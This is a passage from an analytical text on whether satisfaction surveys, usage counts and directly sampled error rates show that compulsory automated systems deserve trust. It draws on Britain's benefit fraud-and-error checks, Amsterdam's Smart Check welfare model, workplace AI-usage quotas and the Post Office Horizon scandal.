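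All 104 respondents used the same accounting system, so its quality can't explain why some were more satisfied than others. Even a perfect correlation in this survey couldn't produce a likelihood ratio for satisfaction, because that requires scores for both a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one.

Seddon and Kiew report one comparison between systems. They chose the accounting system partly because they knew its introduction had run into difficulties. Its users gave an average satisfaction score of 4.68 out of 7, significantly below the 5.56 that users of commercial accounting systems had given in an earlier survey with the same questions. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but if captive users' reports are evidence, people who had to use a system with known problems should report lower satisfaction, and they did. The two groups' scores overlapped a lot, though. If they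 followed a normal distribution, more than a quarter of the troubled system's users were more satisfied than the average user of the commercial ones. An average across many users is therefore much stronger evidence than the opinion of one or two.

For an independent check, Hsieh and colleagues studied a call centre at China's largest mobile phone company, where staff had to use the customer-management software. In April 2007 they asked staff how satisfied they were with it. Five months later they obtained each person's service score from the company's quality-assurance team, which reviewed a random sample of that person's recorded calls and judged whether the service was timely, accurate, reliable, attentive and courteous. They had complete records for 163 employees.

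Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.19 with the service scores. Staff members' dedication, knowledge and background explained 14.6% of the variation in service quality, and adding satisfaction raised this to 18.8%. The link was stronger among staff who knew less about the company's products and procedures, probably because they had less knowledge to rely on when the software didn't help. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters in practice, and for a company with millions of callers they may be right. But a manager who relied on satisfaction instead of listening to calls would learn very little about service quality.

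The customers' own ratings were even less closely related to staff satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.02. This may mean less than it appears to, since the average rating was 9.6 out of 10 and hardly varied between employees. The service scores are also limited because they measured how well employees served customers with the software, and accuracy was only one of five equally weighted criteria. An employee who gave a customer the wrong bill could still score fairly well by being prompt and courteous.

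Goodhue and colleagues (2000), in *User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance*, found almost no earlier research that explicitly tested users' evaluations against objectively measured performance, so they tested this in a controlled experiment on compulsory systems. Evaluations of how well the system suited the task were related to one measure of performance but not to another. This mixed result fits the call-centre findings. Users' opinions contain some information about how well the work goes, but how much is uncertain. Neither study measured how often the system itself was wrong.

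### What users are in a position to see

The example of 1,000 captive users assumed that everyone the system served badly knew it. Let *b* be the share it serves badly and *d* the share of those people who notice. If everyone else is satisfied, the satisfaction score is 1 − *bd*. When 40% are badly served and all of them notice, the score is 60%. When only a fifth of them notice, it is 92%. A much better system that fails 8% of its users, all of whom notice, also scores 92%. Surveying more people won't separate the two systems, because the agency also needs to know how many errors go unnoticed, and the survey doesn't measure that.

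Some mistakes also please the person affected. Suppose a benefits system gets 400 out of 1,000 payments wrong, underpaying 200 people and overpaying 200. If only the underpaid people are dissatisfied, the satisfaction score is 80%, although just 60% of the payments are correct. People whom the agency rightly refuses may also be furious. Satisfaction with a decision partly measures whether people got what they wanted, which under a contract such as "pays the correct benefit" is different from whether the decision was right.

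This makes it risky to apply the findings about office systems to people who are subject to automated decisions. A clerk who keeps a department's accounts can compare the balance on the screen with the receipts, and a Hong Kong resident knows whether the immigration gate opened. Both could see much of what their system did, so their opinions had a fair chance of reflecting its quality. An applicant for home care has no similar way to check a funding level, so an agency would learn more about errors by surveying the assessors, who see many results.

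Users' reports are much stronger evidence about what happens to them directly. They know whether they could complete a form without help and whether the website lost their answers. They know how long they waited, sometimes better than the agency does, because it may start counting only when it accepts an application as complete. If an interview or an automated letter humiliated them, their own account is the main evidence, and an audit of payments would not detect the humiliation. So for a contract such as "decides within four weeks" or "treats applicants with respect", a well-run survey can come close to measuring trustworthiness, provided that people feel able to answer honestly. The patients of Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist without a medical degree, could have reported accurately on whether she was rude and how long they waited, but they had no way to report that she was unqualified.

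Agencies may also be able to show people more. Goodhue and colleagues suggest that users' evaluations might follow performance more closely if users were told how well they had done. A benefits agency could similarly send each claimant the income, dates and deductions it had used, to check against their own payslips. It could then ask whether those details were right, a question claimants can answer far more reliably than whether they trust the system.

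## The view that oversight should measure the system's decisions directly

An agency that wants to know how often it pays the wrong benefit can recalculate a sample of its payments, without asking anyone what they think of the service. The result doesn't depend on whether people could have left, noticed a mistake or felt able to complain, so it is no weaker as evidence when users cannot opt out.

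Some agencies have used automated systems on people who cannot opt out, without even checking the algorithms for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on four years of investigating such systems in five European countries. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

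### From a contract to an error rate

Direct measurement starts by making the contract specific. "Pays the correct benefit" is too vague until someone specifies which rules apply, which date's circumstances count and how large a discrepancy can be ignored. The agency then draws a random sample of decisions, which has to include refusals and cases that nobody has complained about, because complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and had the energy to pursue it.

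People who had no part in the original decisions then decide each case again. Ideally they record their own answer before they see the system's, since a checker who sees the system's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. They also record the direction of each error. A tool that wrongly refuses 4% of applicants and wrongly pays 1% has the same error rate as a tool that does the reverse, but most applicants would prefer the second because it wrongly refuses fewer people.

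The agency then has to find out what harm the errors caused. The same mistake may cost two people £10 a week each but put only one of them behind with the rent. The file won't usually show this, so someone has to ask the people affected how long the error lasted, what they went without and whether a late payment made up for it.

### What 400 cases can show

Suppose checkers decide 400 randomly chosen cases again and find that 20 of the original decisions were wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%. The standard error, which measures how much such estimates typically vary from one random sample to another, is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 3% to 7%.

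The total number of decisions hardly affects this precision. A sample of 400 gives about as precise an estimate for 4 million decisions as for 40,000. To halve the width of the interval, though, an agency has to check four times as many cases.

Finding 20 errors in 400 cases is about 800 times more probable if the true error rate is 5% than if it is 10%. This is much stronger evidence than most attitude surveys can provide. In the earlier example, a high satisfaction score was 1.5 times more probable for the better tool than for the worse one.

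The same sample provides almost no information about small groups. If people with a particular disability make up 5% of applicants, a sample of 400 will include about 20 of them. If one of those 20 decisions is wrong, the group's estimated error rate is again 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Finding no errors wouldn't be very reassuring either, because if the system got 10% of the group's cases wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in eight.

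The agency can solve this by oversampling, which means checking a larger share of the group's cases than of everyone else's. Suppose it checks 400 cases from the group and finds 48 errors, and checks 380 from everyone else and finds 19. The error rate is 12% for the group, with an interval of roughly 9% to 15%, and 5% for everyone else. Pooling the two samples would give 8.6%, which is too high because the group supplies more than half the checked cases but only 5% of applicants. Weighting each rate by share of applicants gives 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 5.4%. If the agency published only this overall figure, it would conceal that the group's error rate was more than twice everyone else's.

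Checkers also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of the real errors and wrongly fault 2% of the correct decisions, a system with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 5.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a system with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 2.8%. An agency therefore has more need for a second team to review the checkers' work when the system is more accurate.

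### Britain's annual check on benefits

Since 1995, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has sampled benefit payments to estimate fraud and error. For the latest estimates, described in DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a specialist team reviewed 13,043 claims for six benefits, about 0.05% of those in payment. The team checks payments regardless of how the department decided them, so the estimates measure the combined work of staff, rules and software, not an AI system.

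Reviewers first check the department's records for its own mistakes. They then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and ask for evidence such as bank statements. They classify each error as fraud, an honest mistake by the claimant, or "official error", meaning a mistake or delay by a public authority. To calculate the intervals, analysts draw 4,000 new samples from the original one and measure how much the estimates vary.

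According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid 3.2% of its benefit spending (£9.9 billion) in the year to March 2026 and underpaid 0.4% (£1.2 billion). The causes of these errors matter a great deal for judging trustworthiness. On Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, 24 claims in 100 were being paid the wrong amount. But overpayments from official error came to only 0.8% of spending on that benefit, while reviewers attributed 6.8% to fraud. The 24 in 100 is therefore not the department's own failure rate, because it includes cases where claimants concealed earnings.

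The direction and size of the errors matter too. The department was underpaying 7 in 100 claims for Disability Living Allowance, which now takes new claims only for children, up from 3 in 100 two years earlier. Every underpayment came from the department's own assessment of what the person should get. Many parents could not have known the right amount, so a satisfaction survey could easily have missed the rise. The department was overpaying a third of claims for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, but more than half of those by less than £10 a week. Even a welcome overpayment can do harm later, because the department can ask for the money back. It recovered £0.6 billion of Universal Credit during the year.

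The sample leaves out people whose claims DWP refused. The department argues that this makes little difference to its estimates, and tests the argument on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. If refused claims had the same error rate as the claims it reviewed, underpayments would rise by £8.4 million. If every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who appeal now, they would rise by £304.8 million, more than four times the published figure of £70 million. The department calls its worst-case scenarios implausible, and it is probably right, since people with strong claims are presumably more likely to appeal. Still, the range is wide, and re-checking a few hundred refusals would narrow it. An agency copying the British model should sample refusals from the start, because a wrongly refused claimant loses the whole benefit.

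Reviewers also skip some of the hardest judgements. They do not re-check the health assessment behind an extra Universal Credit payment that goes to about 2 million households.

British claimants must take part in the check, including an interview that lasts between half an hour and two hours. Compulsory participation largely avoids the problem of unhappy people ignoring a questionnaire, but claimants who don't take part can lose the benefit. Reviewers initially record these cases as fraud, then look for signs that the suspicion was wrong. When the department began taking account of evidence from people who had returned to Universal Credit, its fraud estimate for the previous year fell by £130 million. Where the contract concerns only how a system handled the information it already had, checkers can work from the files without contacting claimants.

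The exercise takes the equivalent of 151 full-time staff, and the results come out about seven months after the main period they cover. That delay is tolerable for a benefit whose rules change slowly, but a supplier might update an AI model several times in that time. An agency using such a model would do better to check a smaller sample every month.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a machine-learning model called Smart Check in much this way before deciding whether to keep it. The model scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation. It used 15 pieces of information, excluding gender and ethnic background, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports stresses that the city did not automatically refuse these applicants, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.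 The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and be less biased than its own staff.

The city measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The staff whom the model was meant to replace had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

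The city tried to correct the model by changing the weight of each past case in its training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite among applications that hadn't needed investigation. On the same test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city published its bias analysis in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, and promised to judge after a pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

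From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its original bias. Investigations mostly became more frequent, but were hardly any more likely to uncover a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

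Smart Check's usage rate was 100% throughout the pilot, and would have been the same if the model had worked perfectly. Checking the model's decisions gave the city a reason to stop. Smart Check had passed the city's main bias test only months earlier, which shows that agencies have to keep checking a system's decisions after it goes live.

The pilot was less useful for explaining why the model failed. Lighthouse Reports thinks a threshold that was too low caused the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff had flagged only about 7% of people under the old process. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since three months of applications may include few wrongful flags in some groups, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error. The old process had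 also stopped during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare it with the model on the same applications.

### Who decides what counts as an error

The main objection to direct measurement is that someone has to write the system's contract before checkers can tell an agency how often the system breaches it. A precise error rate may look neutral even when it is based on contract terms that the people affected would reject.

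Amsterdam's results show how much depends on that choice. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

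The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong. The city could not have fixed all four at once. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another did not need investigating, and a model wrongly flags 10% of each group. It has then wrongly flagged an eighth of the blameless people in the first group and a fifth of those in the second. More checking can't settle which of these comparisons matters most. Correcting for one characteristic can also make things worse for people with another. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the gap grew after the city adjusted the model for nationality.

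A council representing claimants in Amsterdam objected to Smart Check. Bias tests can address the objection that a model singles out certain groups, but not an objection to the city screening applicants for suspicion at all, because even a perfectly unbiased model would still screen them.

Claimants and other citizens also differ over how much accuracy they would give up for a faster decision. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked 987 Americans about this tradeoff, a fifth of whom said they claimed welfare. Participants imagined a benefit decision that took public servants eight weeks. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections, which gave 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. For each one, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely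 the AI program). Some answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought someone in the other group would.

Among the 506 who answered for themselves, saving a week made up for about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. Claimants were more averse to the AI program than non-claimants in all 36 combinations, by 0.3 to 12.8 points, with an average of 5.9. An overall average would mostly hide this difference. If claimants are a fifth of the population and the gap is 5.9 points, the overall average will be 1.2 points below the non-claimants' answer but 4.7 points above the claimants'.

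Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. The American study was exploratory, and only about 100 claimants answered for themselves.

The British part of the research had 1,462 participants, 48% of whom claimed Universal Credit. It used 20 combinations and a starting point of four weeks, and participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. Saving a week now made up for a 5-point loss of accuracy, and claimants were again more averse to the AI, by 5.7 points. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers with an average error of 0.9 points, which could have been chance. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, and did no better if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits themselves. This one-sided misunderstanding is the more convincing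 result because Dong and colleagues had preregistered their prediction of it.

These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale. The answers also date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes to AI may have changed. But given these findings, it is risky for officials to write the contract by imagining what claimants want. Telling participants that people could appeal against a wrongful rejection made no clear difference to their preferences, so an agency shouldn't assume that adding an appeal makes a less accurate system acceptable.

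A defender of direct measurement can reply that affected people could help write the contract while independent checkers measure whether the system keeps to it. Claimants know how a wrongful refusal harms them, and a survey is a good way to find out what they want, but trained checkers can better judge whether a particular refusal was wrong.

The division of labour works best if checkers publish each kind of error separately. Suppose system A wrongly refuses 4% of applicants and wrongly pays 1%, while system B wrongly refuses 1% and wrongly pays 6%. A has fewer total errors, 5% against 7%. If a panel of claimants decides that a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, A scores 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 and B scores 1 × 3 + 6 = 9, so B is better. Taxpayers might prefer a different weight. B is better whenever a wrongful refusal counts for more than about 1.7 wrongful payments, so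 if the two groups favour different systems, they can see that they disagree about whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

The panel could start from legislation, which already defines who is entitled to a benefit and how much they should get. Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include accuracy, avoiding unfair bias, redress and regular feedback from the people affected. The panel would still have to decide how much delay is tolerable, which groups to oversample and what error rate should stop the system. It should decide these things before anyone sees the results, or the agency will be tempted to pick the measure it did best on.

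### Who does the checking

An agency that checks its own decisions has an interest in the result. Britain's reviewers belong to a separate team, but the same department employs them, and officers from benefit operations have to confirm each error the reviewers find. As an outside safeguard, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments for Parliament, reviews the sampling method and the computer code every year and re-checks a random selection of the cases.

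The outside auditor has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. NAO's *Department for Work and Pensions Accounts 2025-26* reports a qualified audit opinion because of the level of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension. The previous year was the 37th in which this happened, according to NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. So an independent measurement can be credible without leading anyone to fix the problem. Much of the problem is fraud, which better decisions by the department would only partly prevent.

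Amsterdam was unusually open with outsiders, but data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run the tests it designed and send back the totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some of the differences were too large to be rounding errors. An auditor with a legal right to see the records could have looked for the cause.

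Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require many public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system, a category that includes tools for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. This could help an agency write a contract and plan how to track any harm. But the organisation that wants to use the system does the assessment itself, and Article 27 doesn't require it to have anyone re-check a random sample of decisions.

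This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some benefit claimants may therefore wait until 2030 before the agency that assesses them has to consider their rights in this way.

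The amending law also makes the assessment easier to complete. Organisations may reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire. A less prominent change may matter more for direct measurement. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, checkers need to know people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council have now given organisations that use high-risk systems a legal basis, previously limited to the companies that supply them, for using such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. A benefits agency therefore has firmer legal ground for testing its system as Amsterdam did, but as Orrick notes, the change does not require the agency to run the test.

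## What usage figures show when AI is required or built in

In March 2025 a large medical-device company in China gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. By the end of the month only 14.8% of them had tried it. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a formal warning the first time, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

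Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the text and time of every query, so they could compare the count the company used to enforce the rule with what employees typed.

### A quota of 200 queries

The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once rose from 46% by the end of April to 59.1% by the end of June, which made the mandate look successful. But among employees who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. They also sent many of their queries late in the month. Each of the last few days accounted for 7–8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

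Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as low quality, meaning repeated or off-task. A query counted as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month. To find off-task queries, they gave a language model each query along with details of the employee's job. The model's labels agreed well with human readers' labels on a sample of 1,000 queries.

The true share of queries that employees sent only to meet the quota is probably higher than 31%. Someone who asked a sensible question about a product they already knew well, or reworded an old question, would have passed as a genuine user. The 31% also includes some genuine queries, because people do repeat a query in the hope of a better answer. But that doesn't easily explain why the repeats clustered near the monthly deadline.

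The mandate did get many people to use a tool they had ignored. This matters for warranted trust because people who have never used an assistant can't base their trust on how well it works. Gong and colleagues can't say how many of the new users started because of the mandate, since it applied to every branch at once and some people would have tried a new tool in its second month anyway. But the number of users rose sharply right after the announcement, so the mandate is still the most likely cause of most of the increase.

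Four in ten employees had still never used the assistant by the end of June, despite the threat of a fine. Requiring people to use AI therefore doesn't always mean that everyone does, and an observer might learn something from those who don't. These employees may have thought the assistant was useless, or their managers may not have enforced the rule.

### Cutting the quota to 100

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the 200-query target time-consuming and hard to reach. In response, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. It had a record of every query but had not looked at the usage data or the queries themselves before making the change.

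The employer announced the cut to its target in a memo, not a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 enforced the old one for the rest of the year. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of the cut. Suppose monthly queries per employee fall by 40 in a branch that has switched and by 11 in branches that have not. The fall of 11 must have some other cause, so the estimated effect of the cut is the remaining fall of 29.

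The method works only if the branches would have followed similar trends without the switch. Before the switch, the branches that later switched were much like those that didn't, and their usage had been changing in a similar way. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the switching dates at random 1,000 times, the estimated effects centred on zero.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% interval |
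|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total queries fell by 30% relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The change in work-related queries was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval is wide. The cut could have reduced work-related queries by as many as 14 per employee per month, or increased them by as many as seven.

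The average also hides opposite changes in work-related queries. Some employees had come within 20 queries of the old target in at least one month. After the cut, they sent about 39 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, but also about 20 fewer work-related ones. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones. The 20 work-related queries that disappeared may have only looked like work and been sent to meet the quota, or the higher target may have sustained some useful habits. Gong and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't know whether employees used the answers.

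The sales result comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. It held up when Gong and colleagues left out each branch in turn, so no single branch explains it. But it doesn't show that the assistant was useful, because asking for 100 fewer queries a month would have left people more time to sell even if the assistant had been useless. Gong and colleagues also suggest that salespeople may have used the assistant for better purposes, or had less end-of-month catching up to interfere with selling. Their data can't separate these explanations.

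Gong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the total number of queries a salesperson sent in a month and their sales. When they separated the queries by type, 100 extra work-related queries were associated with sales about 1.8% higher, and 100 extra repeated or off-task queries with sales about 2.5% lower. These are only correlations, and a salesperson with more customers would naturally have more work to ask about. Still, a manager who sees only the total would miss both relationships.

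The study didn't measure whether employees trusted the assistant, or how often its answers were right. Its "high-quality" label describes only the question, so an engineer who asked a precise question about a regulation and got the wrong answer could still count as a good user. If the contract is "gives correct information from the company's records", someone would have to check the answers against the records to see whether the assistant fulfills it.

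### Tokens and leaderboards

Other employers require staff to use a set number of tokens, the pieces of text (each about three-quarters of a word) that a language model reads and writes, or to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The consultancy Accenture told senior staff that their use of its main AI tools would be a "visible input" to promotion discussions, according to the Financial Times, cited in Jordamøn (2026). Jordamøn also reports that the payments company Block requires everyone to use generative AI daily and includes this in performance evaluations.

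Token counts are in one respect an even worse measure than queries, because they depend heavily on the kind of task. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) describes research finding that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, can use a thousand times as many tokens as more basic tools. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per person, or as much text as several thousand long novels. People can't have read more than a tiny fraction of it, so the total is weak evidence of how many of them found the tools helpful.

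Some employees have inflated their AI usage figures. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to meet usage metrics. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* reports that Amazon wanted four in five of its developers to use AI every week, and that some staff set an AI agent to work on unnecessary tasks. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, several employees admitted cheating to climb the company's rankings. One had started after their managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

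Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews. Some thought managers were watching it anyway, and one told the Financial Times that there was "so much pressure" to use the tools. A company's written policy therefore doesn't show whether its usage figures reflect free choices, because employees who believe that low use will harm their careers will behave much as they would under a quota.

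High token use doesn't show that an engineer has become more productive, though counting tokens may encourage people to try AI. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that people are slow to change how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. Even if Bosworth's estimate is right, this engineer presumably used so many tokens because they were useful for the work, and other engineers could match the total without getting any of the benefit.

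Both leaderboards have since closed. Meta's disappeared two days after the press reported it. The company told Fortune (2026) that the employee who built it had taken it down without being asked. A separate official dashboard for software engineers reportedly remained. Amazon said its leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging AI use, but several employees suspected that cheating and cost were the real reasons it closed. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

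Employers seem to have dropped the leaderboards more because of cost than because they doubted what the numbers meant. Vincent Gusdorf, who leads AI analysis at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that companies learned restraint "as bills started to pile in". The leaderboards could well return if AI becomes cheaper.

Press reports can establish that some employees inflate their AI use, but not how many. The medical-device study gives a proportion for one company, where the penalty was an explicit fine and the tool was a chat assistant. At a technology company whose engineers run agents all day, the share of use that is wasted could be much larger or smaller.

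Employees also have reasons to exaggerate when asked directly. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. In *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Dunham (2026) interviewed two Harvard Business School professors, Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, about a related behaviour they call "symbolic adoption", in which employees who feel that AI threatens their professional identity agree in meetings to use it and then avoid it. Narayandas saw the same thing with early sales software, when salespeople refused to enter their data because it might reveal how they won deals.

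A company could therefore have high usage and enthusiastic staff even though few people benefited from the tool. It could also have employees who benefit from AI but resent the quota. The company couldn't tell from either figure which situation it was in.

### AI that comes with another product

A quota is unnecessary when AI is built into a product people already need. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took the company to court over how it told customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. The regulator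 alleges that Microsoft didn't mention a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot.

The regulator alleges that subscribers learned about the Classic plan only after they had begun to cancel. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that Microsoft had concealed it so that more people would be on the more expensive plans, according to Verdict. She also pointed out that the Office programs have few substitutes and that many people would not cancel lightly. Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation in 2026 into whether Microsoft had misled customers there (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

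The regulators are concerned with consumer law, but the alleged omission also affects how useful the subscription figures are as evidence. Suppose the plan costs $100 a year without Copilot and $150 with it, and a subscriber would pay up to $200 for Word and Excel alone. If the only alternative is to cancel, this person will renew at $150 even if Copilot is worth nothing to them. They would renew even if Copilot were a nuisance, as long as they would pay less than $50 a year to remove it.

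Now suppose the same subscriber sees both plans side by side. They will choose the $150 plan only if they think Copilot is worth at least $50 a year. The company might report the same number of Copilot subscribers in either case, but those subscribers would have made a judgement about Copilot only if they had seen both plans. Even then, some people let a subscription renew without reading the options, so the company would learn more from those who actively picked a plan.

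As the ACCC describes it, the people most likely to discover the cheaper Classic plan were those already prepared to give up Word and Excel. If few people switched to it, that would be poor evidence that everyone else wanted Copilot.

Companies can also count activity instead of subscriptions, which is a better measure if users have to start the activity themselves. Someone who opens an assistant every day for six months, with no quota and an easy way to ignore it, has probably found a use for it. But if a program automatically puts a summary at the top of every email, the company can record millions of uses by people who scroll past the summaries. Interpreting a usage figure for built-in AI requires knowing what people had to do to be counted and what they would have had to do to avoid being counted.

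### Phone lines that a bot answers first

People who call a large public agency, such as the US Social Security Administration, often have to go through an automated system before they can speak to anyone. The number of calls the system answers therefore depends mainly on how many people need the agency. The share of calls it "resolves" seems more informative, but that figure depends on how the agency defines "resolves".

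Suppose 1,000 people call an agency and a bot answers. It gives 300 of them the right answer, and they hang up satisfied. Another 250 get a wrong answer, believe it and hang up. Another 150 give up in frustration, and the remaining 300 reach a member of staff. If the agency counts every call that ends without a transfer as resolved, it will report a resolution rate of 70%, although the bot helped only 30% of callers.

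Under this definition, the resolution rate can rise as the service gets worse. If the agency cuts its staff and the queue grows, 100 of the 300 callers waiting for a person may also hang up. If the software counts them as resolved, along with the others who never spoke to anyone, the rate rises to 80%, even though the bot hasn't changed and 100 more people have gone without help.

Usage can rise for the same reason, since a person who calls three times about one missing payment adds three calls to the total. An agency could link repeat calls and stop counting the earlier ones as resolved, which would remove some frustrated callers from its success rate. It would still miss most of the 250 people who believed a wrong answer, because they have no reason to call again until a payment stops or a deadline passes. The agency would have to listen to a sample of calls and compare the bot's answers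 with the callers' records to find them.

### Six million transactions a day

The history of Horizon, a non-AI accounting system used in Britain's post offices, shows how much harm can follow when an organisation treats a system's wide use as proof that it is reliable. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as self-employed contractors, had to keep their accounts on Horizon from around 2000. When a branch held less cash than Horizon had recorded, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and many used their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

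In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, published an interim review of sub-postmasters' complaints. The review described two software defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office responded that Horizon worked effectively, saying that around 68,000 people used it in more than 11,500 branches and that it successfully processed over six million transactions a day.

The six million transactions a day, like Australia's 200,000 compulsory aged-care assessments, showed that the system could handle the volume, not that people trusted it. Branches could hardly have kept trading if a large share of transactions had gone wrong, but they could have done so with an error rate high enough to ruin people. One error per million transactions would have meant six errors a day, or more than 2,000 a year, and a single large one could bankrupt a sub-postmaster.

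The Post Office made a more sophisticated argument from scale in *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court case brought by 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters. The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, started from the roughly three million monthly accounts that branches had produced over Horizon's lifetime, estimated how many could have been affected by bugs, and concluded that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. In the 2019 judgment on Horizon's reliability, Mr Justice Fraser rejected the calculation because it depended on assumptions that the evidence didn't support.

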